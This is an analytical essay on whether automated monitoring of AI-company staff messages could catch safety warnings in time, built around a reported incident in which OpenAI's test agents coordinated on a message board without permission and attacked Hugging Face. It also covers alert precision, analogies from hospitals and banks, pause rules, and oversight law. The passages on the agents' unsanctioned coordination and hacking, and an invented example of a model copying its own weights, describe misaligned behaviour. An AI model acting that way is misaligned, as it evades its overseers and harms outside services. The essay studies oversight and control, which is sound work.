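Almost everything public about the staff's side of the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI. The company invited outside investigators, two from the research group METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They say that, apart from the exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they were investigating the agents' behaviour, and only from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the May sighting and the detection on 19 July.

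Even within those limits, the investigators could not read everything. They had well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries, and relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to analyse them, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. A much fuller set of data arrived late in the investigation and changed the investigators' understanding of what the agents had been trying to do. Jackson and Ford object that the company being examined chose its investigators and decided what they could see.

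The accident investigations described earlier had much better access. The Rogers Commission questioned Mulloy, Lund and Boisjoly by name and published what they said. Valukas had a similar conflict of interest because he was working for GM, but his team had far more interviews and documents to work from. OpenAI's report does not name the on-call staff who let the June run continue, explain what they were thinking, or identify the team that saw the message board in May.

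The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply to his questions insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs he requested. Employees who could supply the missing information have reason to be careful. Korbak, Wang and Balesni recount in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, two of whom had worked on the incident investigation.

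The public record doesn't show whether the May team wrote down its observation, where it might have done so, or who read it. It also doesn't show whether the on-call staff knew about the observation on 27 June, when they decided not to stop the run. OpenAI could answer these questions from its own message archive in an afternoon, and the answers would be better evidence of whether a monitor could have helped than anything now public. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

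## Whether software can pick warnings out of staff messages

Once OpenAI had an incident ticket in July, a program could have used the ticket's wording to search for earlier messages. Finding a warning is much harder before there is any incident to search from. The third premise of the argument for monitoring is that software can do this with a tolerable number of false alarms. That depends partly on how well a language model interprets what staff write, but more on how rare real warnings are.

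### From a chat message to an alert

A plausible monitor would work in six steps. The first example, in which an engineer noticed that a scoring script was dropping a third of the long transcripts, can illustrate them.

1. The program collects new messages, document comments and tickets. It skips whatever the company has put off limits, such as medical or legal files.
2. It groups messages into threads, because a reply like "yes, about a third" means nothing without the question above it.
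3. A language model reads each thread alongside a written definition of a warning. It estimates the chance that the thread contains one and quotes the relevant passage.
4. The program merges duplicates. If people discuss the dropped transcripts in three channels, the recipient should get one alert with three links.
5. It ranks what is left by how likely each warning is to be real and how bad the harm could be.
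6. A person reads the top of the list, and dismisses each item or passes it on.

Reading everything is the cheap part. At forty words each, 150,000 messages come to six million words a day, a small job for a company that runs language models for a living. The definition in the third step is harder to get right. A company might write:

A passage is a warning if it gives a specific reason to think that a safety test, safeguard or security control does not work the way the people relying on it believe, and if nobody in the thread has confirmed a fix.

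This definition would catch the engineer's message, which contains no alarming words, and exclude most general talk about the dangers of AI. It would also exclude the OpenAI testers who thought that GPT-4o felt slightly off, because they could not give a specific reason. A looser definition would include them, but it would also include every other vague worry at the company.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem when they used language models to infer pilots' errors from witness accounts of accidents in general aviation (mostly private flying). The models struggled with field-specific reasoning, so the researchers had them work step by step through an established classification of human error. AI safety has no classification based on nearly as many accidents. A company's first definition would therefore be partly guesswork, and reviewers would have to revise it as they saw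 what it let through.

### Why alarming words are a poor guide

At most companies, a message about a product helping to kill thousands of people would stand out. At an AI company somebody probably writes one every day, because designing tests for that danger is their job. NASA's paperwork had the same problem with the word "catastrophe". The messages that matter can be much milder, as these invented ones show:

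| Message | What it looks like | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "It tried to copy its own weights in 14 of 200 runs." | A model is trying to escape | Researchers built a test to measure this, and had expected a higher number |
| "Funny, this week's scores match last week's to the third decimal." | Small talk | The script is reading an old file, and nobody has tested the new model |
| "Love that the filter is 'on' again. Very reassuring." | Praise | The filter has failed twice without anyone noticing |
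| "Moved the biology filter to the old server for now." In another channel: "Switching off the old server on Friday." | Two routine notices | The filter will stop working on Friday |

A program that searched for frightening words would flag only the first message, which is harmless. A good language model with the whole thread would probably interpret the first and third correctly. Interpreting the second requires knowledge of how the tests work, since identical scores are sometimes the expected result of a rerun.

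The fourth is the unconnected kind of warning. Grouping by thread does not help here because the two halves are in different threads. Comparing every thread with every other is impractical, since 15,000 threads a day would make about 112 million pairs. The program would instead have to keep an index of the things people mention, such as servers, tests and models, and compare only threads that share one. This works when both people use the same name for the same thing, but it would fail wherever one name covers two different things, as GM's part number did.

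Many messages that describe a real safety problem come from the people who are fixing it. For example, someone writes that a script is dropping transcripts, and an hour later someone else writes that a new version is running. A monitor that waited a day before raising an alert would avoid many alerts about problems staff had already fixed, but the delay could be harmful just before a launch.

Even people who deliberately report a problem produce untidy text. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analyses 2,208 voluntary reports from pilots at a European airline, which the airline had listed as pilot error. The researchers discarded 464 of them (21%), mostly because they were incomplete or in the wrong category. Chat messages will be worse, because nobody writes them for a safety analyst to read.

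### Five warnings in 150,000 messages

Suppose a company has 3,000 staff who each write 50 messages a day, and five of those 150,000 messages contain a real warning. The base rate is then one in 30,000.

If the monitor had a recall of 90%, it would flag 4.5 of the five real warnings on an average day. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages, it would produce 150 false alarms a day. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are real warnings, would be 4.5 out of 154.5, or about 3%. With a tenth as many false alarms, or 15 a day, precision would rise to about 23%.

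The base rate is the least certain of these numbers. Five real warnings a day is more than a thousand a year. That is reasonable if a warning can be about any flawed safety test, but far too many if it has to be about something that could plausibly lead to a disaster. The table also includes a second case, with one real warning per five-day week.

| Real warnings | False-alarm rate | Real warnings flagged per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
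|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a day | 0.1% | 4.5 | 150 | 3% |
| 5 a day | 0.01% | 4.5 | 15 | 23% |
| 1 a week | 0.1% | 0.18 | 150 | 0.1% |
| 1 a week | 0.01% | 0.18 | 15 | 1% |

A system with a precision of 3% could still be workable. At ten minutes each, 155 alerts take about 26 hours to review, which is a day's work for three or four people. A company with 3,000 staff can afford that. The reviewers would have to do most of the sorting, because the company can't send 155 alerts a day to its head of safety. They would also read about 150 passages a day from colleagues who had said nothing important, and those colleagues may reasonably mind.

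If staff sent one warning a week, the same reviewers would read more than 800 alerts for each real warning, and few people could do that well for long.

### Giving the monitor less to search

Grouping messages into threads seems to improve precision a lot, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same. If the average thread has ten messages, the monitor judges 15,000 threads instead of 150,000 messages. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per thread, it raises 15 false alarms a day and precision is 23%.

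But the rate may not stay the same. If each message in a ten-message thread kept its own 0.1% chance of setting off the monitor, about 1% of threads would contain a false alarm, and the reviewers would be back to 150 a day. Grouping helps only if false alarms cluster in the same few threads, or if the model makes fewer mistakes when it can see the whole thread. Both seem likely. One heated discussion of a frightening test result could account for a dozen flagged messages, and a later reply such as "fixed, rerunning now" can often show the model that an alarming message needs no review.

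It would also help to have a second model investigate each flagged thread before it reaches a person. For the dropped transcripts, that model could open the scoring script, count how many long runs the script discards and look for a later fix. If the second model removed 90% of the 150 false alarms and mistakenly removed 10% of the real warnings, reviewers would get about 19 alerts a day, four of them real. The improvement would be smaller if the two models often made the same mistakes. Checking the code avoids some of these shared mistakes because the evidence comes from the code rather than the wording of the message.

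The company could also search a smaller pool in which warnings are more common. Before Monday's launch, the monitor might look only at messages about the tests the launch depends on. Suppose there are 2,000 of these and two contain a real warning. With the original recall and false-alarm rate, the monitor would flag, on average, 1.8 real warnings and two false ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be real. After an incident, searching for earlier mentions of the problem works for the same reason.

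A narrow search is probably the most practical way to start, and it means reading far fewer people's messages. But it would miss warnings in places nobody thought to include. A search of GM's engineering complaints alone, for instance, would have missed the Wisconsin trooper's conclusion about the airbags.

### Where to set the threshold

The two false-alarm rates in the table come from a worse model and a better one. With any given model, a company can reduce false alarms only by raising the score required for an alert, which also misses some real warnings.

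Suppose a strict setting finds 3.5 of the day's five warnings with 15 false alarms, and a loose one finds 4.5 with 150. The loose setting finds one more warning each day but raises 135 more false alarms. At $30 of staff time per review, the company pays about $4,000 for that extra warning. If the warning has even a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a billion-dollar accident, it is worth $100,000 on average, far more than the company paid.

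In general, a review is worthwhile when the chance that the warning is real exceeds the cost of the review divided by the value of finding a real warning. With these numbers, the cut-off is $30 divided by $100,000, or about one in 3,300. Reviewers should therefore read even messages that almost certainly contain no real warning, and a company that tunes its monitor until most alerts are real has probably set the threshold much too high.

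This reasoning wrongly assumes that a reviewer reads the 150th alert as carefully as the first. People pay less attention to alerts when most of them prove false or trivial, which is known as alert fatigue. Hospital staff, for example, learn to dismiss bedside alarms and prescription warnings because they go off so often for harmless reasons.

If reviewers tire as alerts increase, a looser monitor can flag more real warnings while the company learns of fewer. Suppose reviewers with about 18 alerts a day recognise 95% of the real warnings, and reviewers with 155 recognise 60%. Under the strict setting, they would recognise 3.3 of the 3.5 real warnings flagged each day. Under the loose setting, they would recognise only 2.7 of 4.5. Those two percentages are invented, but a company could measure its own by slipping known warnings into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they pass on.

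A company should therefore set the threshold so that its reviewers can read every alert attentively, and hire more reviewers as long as the extra warnings justify the cost. It should also keep checking the threshold against new material, to avoid OceanGate's mistake with the Titan's alarm.

### Hospital incident reports

Hospitals provide the nearest evidence from real text. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used 101,239 incident reports that staff at a large Canadian health system filed between 2017 and 2025. A committee had classed 1,037 of them, or 1%, as high-severity, meaning a patient had died or suffered substantial harm. The researchers trained language models on most of the reports and had them rank the remaining fifth by severity, using only the written description of what happened.

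Of the 200 reports that the best model ranked highest, 81% were high-severity, and these made up 77% of all the high-severity reports in the test. When the researchers instead ranked the same reports by the severity ratings that staff had chosen when filing them, 24% of the top 200 were high-severity, and these made up 21% of the total. The model did about as well when the researchers trained it on older reports and tested it on the newest.

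This is encouraging for the proposal because the person who writes something down often misjudges how serious it is, and a model can apparently do much better from the same description. Ranking reports also worked better than sorting them into categories. The same underlying model, when trained to categorize, had a precision of only 65% in its top 200.

Precision would be much lower at the base rate of staff messages. The test set contained about 20,000 reports, so the roughly 38 non-severe ones in the top 200 amount to a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. A monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate, applied to 150,000 messages with five real warnings, would flag about four real ones and 285 false ones. Its precision would be about 1%, compared with 81% in the hospital, only because real warnings would be 300 times rarer than severe reports were in the test set.

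The estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues assumed that any report specialists had not sent to the committee was not severe. Some of the 38 may have been severe events that the specialists overlooked, which would mean the model did better than estimated. But severe reports that both the specialists and the model overlooked do not count as misses, so the model's recall may be overestimated.

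Hospital reports are also easier for software to sort than staff messages. Somebody had decided that each event was worth reporting, and most of the severe harm had already happened, whereas a warning in a chat channel is about something that may never happen. The researchers also had hundreds of severe cases to train on, all from the same health system. An AI company might have a few dozen past warnings to use as examples, and fewer if it has never recorded them properly. Tom Goodmanson, who runs a company that sells workplace safety software, argues in the British Safety Council's *AI won't fix a broken safety culture* that software without reliable incident reports could flag the wrong things and miss others. He offers no data, but his argument could make his own company's software harder to sell.

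### Counting deaths instead of reading reports

England's National Health Service (NHS) has built a warning system that avoids most of the difficulties of language by tracking deaths instead of analyzing text. The Maternity Outcomes Signal System, which the NHS began rolling out to all its maternity services in late 2025, counts stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies carried to term. For each hospital site, it compares that count with the number expected from the national average and the site's number of births, and keeps a running total of the difference. When the total crosses a threshold, the system emails the people responsible. According to NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025), the maternity unit must then carry out a safety check within eight working days.

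NHS England describes an amber signal as a 95% chance that the increase is real, and a red one as a 99% chance. Those figures may be too high. If statisticians calculated them in the usual way, from how rarely an unchanged unit would signal by chance, they ignore the base rate. If three of 120 units have really become more dangerous and 5% of the others signal by chance, there will be about six false signals and at most three real ones. NHS England does caution that a signal doesn't necessarily mean a service is unsafe.

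It also reports that the system would have flagged units that later had serious incidents. That is reassuring only if the system would have flagged few of the units that had no serious incidents.

The NHS developed the system in response to an inquiry into maternity care in East Kent, in south-east England. In an April 2026 board paper, East Kent Hospitals (2026) recorded four stillbirths in January and a further amber signal. An independent review later found that eight babies stillborn at the trust's hospitals between June 2025 and March 2026 might have survived with better care, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026), which draws on a BBC report. The signal apparently pointed to a real problem, but the main limitation of a system that counts deaths is that it can respond only after babies have died.

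The review found weaknesses in how staff managed high-risk pregnancies, assessed women on arrival and escalated concerns. Midwives or doctors could have written about any of these before there were enough deaths to cross a threshold. The chance of an earlier warning is the best reason to read text as well as count outcomes. The UK government's *World-first AI system to warn of NHS patient safety concerns*, an announcement from June 2025, describes a wider planned system that would analyse hospital data together with reports from healthcare staff. It gives no results, and the staff would have chosen to submit those reports.

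An AI company could also count events, such as agents leaving their test environment or safety tests failing and then passing on a rerun. These events would be much more common than written warnings, and counting them would not require anyone to read a colleague's messages. But the counts would miss dangers that nobody had thought to track.

### Banks, and the warnings a monitor drops

Banks' surveillance of staff messages is closest to the proposal in method, but its purpose is different. Compliance teams look for breaches of fairly well-defined rules, often by people trying to hide them, whereas a safety monitor would look for loosely defined hazards that people mostly discuss openly. A bank's false-alarm rate would therefore be a poor guide to an AI company's, which could be higher or lower.

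The task is not easy even with defined rules. *ReguSim* (2026) tested whether language models could tell if each of 900 marked records in simulated trading data was part of a market manipulation scheme. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only if both are perfect. The best model's score ranged from 70.5% to 83.5% depending on the type of manipulation. Manipulation is presumably much rarer in real trading than in the test, so precision there would be lower.

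The researchers also replaced any names that revealed an actor's role, so that models had to rely on the records themselves. A fair test of a safety monitor would also have to remove clues to the answer. For example, if an old thread ends with "this is what caused the outage", the tester would have to cut the thread off before that line.

A second study from banking concerns the opposite mistake, dismissing alerts that are real matches. Banks check customers' names against sanctions lists, and staff have to clear the many alerts caused by similar names. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested models that a bank can run on its own computers, using invented customers and real sanctions lists. The models left much less work for second-level human reviewers than a fixed rule did, but they also cleared about 2% of the listed people whom the rule had escalated. The study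 recommends that humans review the alerts a model dismisses rather than the ones it escalates.

That is good advice for a safety monitor but very hard to follow. In the illustrative company, a monitor with 90% recall misses one real warning every two days, among the roughly 300,000 messages it does not flag in that time. Someone who read 1,000 of those messages at random every day would find a missed warning about once every 300 working days. Reviewers would do better to sample threads that scored just below the threshold, and the company could plant realistic test warnings to see how many the monitor misses. Neither method would reveal a kind of warning that nobody had imagined.

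### What a direct test would need

None of these studies tested whether software can find safety warnings in the everyday messages of an AI company's staff before anyone knows the outcome. Realistic data is hard to get because few employers would hand over their staff's messages. Research on insider threats, where software looks for employees who might steal data or do damage, has the same problem. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) relies mainly on two datasets in which both the employees and their misdeeds are simulated. People who write a fake warning usually know that it is a warning, and probably make it clearer than the engineer's aside about dropped transcripts.

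An AI company could use its own archive instead, but measuring recall properly would take a lot of work. If true recall were 90%, the testers would need about 35 known warnings to estimate it to within ten percentage points. At five warnings a day, they would have to search a week's messages by hand, which is just over a million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 2,900 hours, and ten seconds is not long enough to recognise the message about identical scores as a warning.

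The easier alternative is to start with problems that came to light later and look for earlier messages about them. That would give some idea of recall, but only for warnings that came true and that somebody managed to trace. The insider-threat study shows how a small choice in the analysis, made by someone who already knows the outcome, can erase or reverse a conclusion. The company would therefore have to set its definition and threshold before anyone looked up what had gone wrong. It would also have to run the monitor on ordinary weeks to learn how many alerts its reviewers would have had to read.

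## Who receives an alert, and what makes them act

The fourth premise of the argument for monitoring is that the people who receive alerts would act on them. If they closed the alerts instead, even a monitor that found every warning would prevent nothing. The French bank Société Générale provides an unusually detailed test of this premise. Its controls raised dozens of alerts about one trader before his bets cost it €4.9 billion, and its inspectors later went through the emails to work out why almost all of the alerts had produced no result.

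### Seventy-four alerts about one trader

Jérôme Kerviel was supposed to make trades that carried little risk because they offset one another. From 2005 he also bet on which way the market would move, and hid those bets behind fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. By January 2008 he held positions worth €49 billion on European share indexes. His bank discovered the positions and sold them all within three days, at a heavy loss.

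Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008) counts 74 alerts about Jérôme Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. The inspectors counted any email exchange as an alert if it involved a control team and revealed an anomaly. They linked 39 of the alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly. One alert was about a trade due to mature on a Saturday.

| What staff were checking | Alerts | Why most went no further |
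|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | Analysts blamed recurring problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his superiors, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Gaps between the trading desk's figures and the accounts | 13 | Staff did not verify his explanations, even improbable ones, and superiors did not react when told |
| Trades with no named counterparty or broker | 10 | Procedures did not tell staff to check his answers or inform their superiors |
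| Large swings in account balances | 7 | The review only confirmed that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of individual trades | 6 | Procedures did not call for checking or escalation |
| Everything else | 13 | Similar reasons, except that one of these alerts exposed the fraud |

Most of the staff did what their procedures required. They asked Kerviel about the anomaly and closed the alert once he had explained it or cancelled the trade. He forged seven emails to support his stories, and he varied his fictitious trades to reduce the chance of facing the same person twice.

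The alerts failed partly because nobody connected them. They were all in emails, so a program that grouped them by trader could have shown them to somebody together. But people with authority had also discounted some of them. In April and May 2007, accounting staff reported anomalies to the head of Kerviel's department and to that manager's superior, and neither reacted. In July the department head received an email about two loans of €500 million for Kerviel's main account, and asked Kerviel only whether they needed renewing.

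The alerts also look more damning now than they would have in 2007. After the fraud, the inspectors searched the bank's trading businesses for people whose trades or behaviour resembled Kerviel's. They examined 315 people and found no one else using his methods. A monitor with the same criteria would therefore have flagged hundreds of innocent people along with him, even though the inspectors wrote those criteria with full knowledge of the fraud.

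The bank was investigating itself. Its inspectors concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know what he was doing, but he has always maintained that they did. In 2016 a French appeals court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

### The alert that worked

The alert that exposed Kerviel began like the others. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) includes a day-by-day account:

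- 7 January 2008: The risk department's daily figures showed an enormous exposure to one small bank. The amount was so large that staff suspected an error.
- 8 January: An employee asked Kerviel about it. She later admitted that she had not understood his answer.
- 9 and 10 January: He cancelled the trades, the exposure disappeared from the daily figures, and the risk department considered the matter closed.
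- 15 January: A different team, which calculated how much capital the bank had to hold, got a result far higher than it expected. An analyst asked Kerviel to explain, did not understand his answer either, and told a manager.
- 17 January: Accounting staff met Kerviel and then asked him for a signed contract or another formal document.
- 18 January: The problem reached managers on the trading side. One of them went to see Kerviel in person and kept pressing him. That evening another offered to telephone someone he knew at the bank that Kerviel now named as his counterparty. The call revealed that the trade was fictitious.

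The capital team was using data from 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades, so cancelling them couldn't remove the problem from its figures. The team also needed an explanation because its own work required a number that made sense. Somebody also finally checked with a person other than Kerviel. Kerviel was building his position throughout those days, so closing the alert on 10 January was probably an expensive mistake.

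The employee who asked on 8 January and the analyst who asked on 15 January had seen the same eight trades, so none of this required better detection. An AI company could copy part of what the analyst's inquiry did differently by requiring evidence from someone other than the person whose work is in question before it closes an alert.

### How an alert could change a decision

Suppose a launch manager wants to ship on Monday and is inclined to treat a worry about the tests as minor. There are several ways an alert can make that worry harder to dismiss, and each has a weakness.

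An automated alert can bypass the line manager. Risk analysts at Société Générale sent their alerts to the trader Jérôme Kerviel and his immediate superiors, and someone further away might have considered them afresh. But senior people often forward a technical alert to the line manager and ask whether everything is all right. When Eurex, a derivatives exchange, wrote to the bank in November 2007 with questions about Kerviel's trading, staff sought to verify his explanations by passing them to his manager. A senior recipient therefore needs someone independent to examine the evidence, and that person needs enough time to do it.

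A manager who knows that software will report bad news to senior staff may also stop reporting it. OceanGate's reliance on its hull sensors was an extreme case. Staff at Société Générale similarly left even very large anomalies unreported because no procedure required them to speak up. An AI company would have to keep its existing rule that people escalate what worries them. It could also measure the share of problems that managers raised before the monitor did. If that share fell after the monitor was introduced, managers would probably be waiting for the software to report problems.

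An alert can also show that several people share a doubt, which makes the doubt harder to dismiss as one engineer's anxiety. How much this should count depends on whether they reached the doubt independently. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of being badly flawed, and an engineer is three times as likely to question a badly flawed test as a sound one. One engineer's doubt raises the chance to about 3%. Four independent doubts raise it to 45%, but if three of the four are repeating the first, it is still about 3%. An alert that lists four people who raised a doubt but doesn't show who had read whose message could badly mislead its recipient.

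A dated record of who received the alert also puts pressure on the recipient, who can't later claim not to have known. Recipients can easily relieve that pressure by writing "reviewed, no action needed". Requiring an answer invites this, and no rule can entirely prevent it, but a company can make it more difficult by asking for a reason that somebody else could check. For example, the recipient of the engineer's message about dropped transcripts might answer that "two thirds of the runs is a decent sample", which a statistician can dispute. If the script drops only long runs, the remaining runs are not a random sample, and the missing ones may be where the model behaves worst.

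A rule that delays the decision until somebody has answered the alert puts the most pressure on people to act. Boisjoly and his colleagues had to prove that Challenger was unsafe to fly. Such a rule would have put the burden of proof on the managers who wanted to launch.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for alerts about its AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. Its monitoring software pages researchers and security engineers when an agent does something dangerous. In the most severe cases, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

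The company planned a broader protocol for any sign of misbehaving agents, whether software or an employee noticed it. The protocol would have three main parts:

- Severity triggers that define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. Agents coordinating without permission would be on the list.
- A list of the teams that have to take part in the response.
- Decision rights, meaning a clear statement of who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

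In August 2026 OpenAI was still developing the triggers and had not settled who would make which decisions. By then its executives had at least shown that they would accept major disruption after an incident. In September its largest planned training run was still on hold, and its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the runs it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

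The thirty-minute rule might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, blocked a weakness they knew about and rebuilt the damaged service. The hacking tests then resumed before the leaders of the response knew that the agents had been communicating, so a rule about when to pause would not have changed that. Staff at Société Générale made a similar mistake when they closed alerts as soon as Kerviel cancelled the trades. A better rule would also require responders to explain why the agents had misbehaved before anyone approved a restart.

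A company could use a slower version for alerts about staff messages, since thirty minutes is far too short to settle most engineering disputes. It could apply the rule only to the few alerts that concern a decision that is both imminent and hard to reverse, because stopping work for every alert would be absurd if most of them were false. The warning about dropped transcripts arrives on Thursday evening, and the launch is on Monday. The launch manager could have until Friday afternoon to show that the script keeps the long runs, rerun the tests or postpone the launch. Checking the script would probably take someone an hour.

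Severity levels written in advance can also give staff a reason not to act, as OpenAI's standard for calling the police did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The protocol should therefore let a responder escalate something that fits none of the triggers, such as the agents' message board in May.

### Six possible recipients

Who receives an alert affects whether anyone acts on it. The recipient has to understand the alert, have some independence from the decision it concerns, and be able to change that decision, but no one meets all three requirements well.

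| Recipient | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Understands the work and can fix it the same day | Often made the decision that the alert questions |
| Safety committee | Combines several kinds of expertise | May only advise, and nobody in particular has to answer |
| Internal audit | Does not answer to the executives and can follow up for months | May lack technical knowledge, and executives can influence it |
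| Board | Can overrule or replace executives | Meets occasionally and depends on what executives tell it |
| Outside evaluator | Has no stake in the launch and may publish | Sees what the company allows, and cannot stop anything |
| Regulator | May have legal power to compel answers or impose penalties | Often hears late, and may not have the staff to respond |

The table understates the risk that each member of a committee will leave an alert for someone else to handle. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone over an intercom who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Unlike those students, committee members can talk to one another, and an alert at work is a much calmer situation. Still,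 a company can avoid most of the risk by assigning each alert to one named person. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's safety leaders, also only makes recommendations, so the people it advises would have to act.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for a team that checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to senior management. Directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Auditors could read documents, attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether a company was keeping its safety commitments only superficially, and employees could bring concerns to them in confidence. Such a team is close to what the monitor's alerts need, since it could also review a sample of the answers to alerts and catch those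 given only as a formality.

Schuett acknowledges that auditors cause friction, that executives find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Executives can also fail to act on auditors' advice. At Barings, they read the auditors' recommendation about Nick Leeson but did not carry it out in time. Auditors are better placed to check whether somebody answered an alert than to be the first to receive it.

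I would send each alert to a named person who can change the decision, set a deadline for answering, and give internal audit access to the alerts and the answers. The board should see only unanswered alerts and serious disagreements. Schuett describes how directors who receive uncoordinated reports from many sources can suffer "assurance fatigue", and sending the board every alert would soon cause it.

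### Evaluators with an employee's access

Outside evaluators could be valuable recipients of alerts because they can tell the public what they find. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. More than a hundred people, most of them researchers or heads of organisations, signed an open letter on how this should work. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators would keep full editorial control, disclose the limits of their access and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

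Anthropic moved first, announcing in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings before publication, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

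OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge.

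By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain such limits publicly, and that right has already proved useful.

These evaluators are studying models, safeguards and the monitoring of agents. Nobody has announced that they will receive warnings from staff messages, and a team that stays for six weeks could not follow up on many. Still, an evaluator with real employee access could publicly report that a company received a serious warning and went ahead, which no internal recipient can do. The threat of such a report might be enough to make the company respond. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded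 Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

### What directors are supposed to know

Leaders also have a legal reason to respond to alerts. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on a company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call these Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. Directors can breach their duty of oversight by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting major risks to them, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just an honest mistake, and courts dismiss most of these claims early.

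In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to tell it about such problems. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

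A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about it, and that it treated the first 737 MAX crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both rulings decided only that the allegations were strong enough to continue, not that the directors were liable. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that senior officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags to those above them.

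Safety is arguably mission critical for a company that warns the public that its own products could be catastrophic, so its directors have good reason to make sure some system alerts them to safety problems. The law doesn't require that system to read anyone's messages, and regular safety reports or a speak-up channel could also meet the legal standard.

Once a monitor exists, directors' duty to respond to warnings matters more. Directors can blame the system if a warning never reached them, but if they receive an alert and do nothing, shareholders have much of the evidence they need to show bad faith. Delaware's focus on bad faith also protects directors who consider an alert, write down why they disagree and turn out to be wrong.

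### Reporting laws in California, Europe and Washington

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and brief its officers and directors on the reports and its responses at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

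This is a duty to respond, but it covers only part of what a monitor might find. The channel is for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic danger as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who sees a scoring script drop some transcripts would probably not think of it as a catastrophic danger. A quarterly briefing could also come weeks after Monday's launch.

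It is also unclear whether the law would protect an engineer whose remark the software picked up. SB 53 protects employees who disclose a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Someone who complained in a team channel without meaning to report anything might not qualify. A company that wanted to use such remarks would have to promise protection itself.

Regulators receive much less. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy think tank IAPS, concludes that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in SB 53 and in similar laws in Illinois and New York. Even when an incident is reportable, the lab has to submit little more than a summary. The laws therefore give regulators no general right to see earlier warnings, and a regulator who wanted them would usually need to know first that something had gone wrong.

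The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to Schuett's proposal. Signatories agree to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board or another independent body that the company's risk management is adequate. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and Meta refused to.

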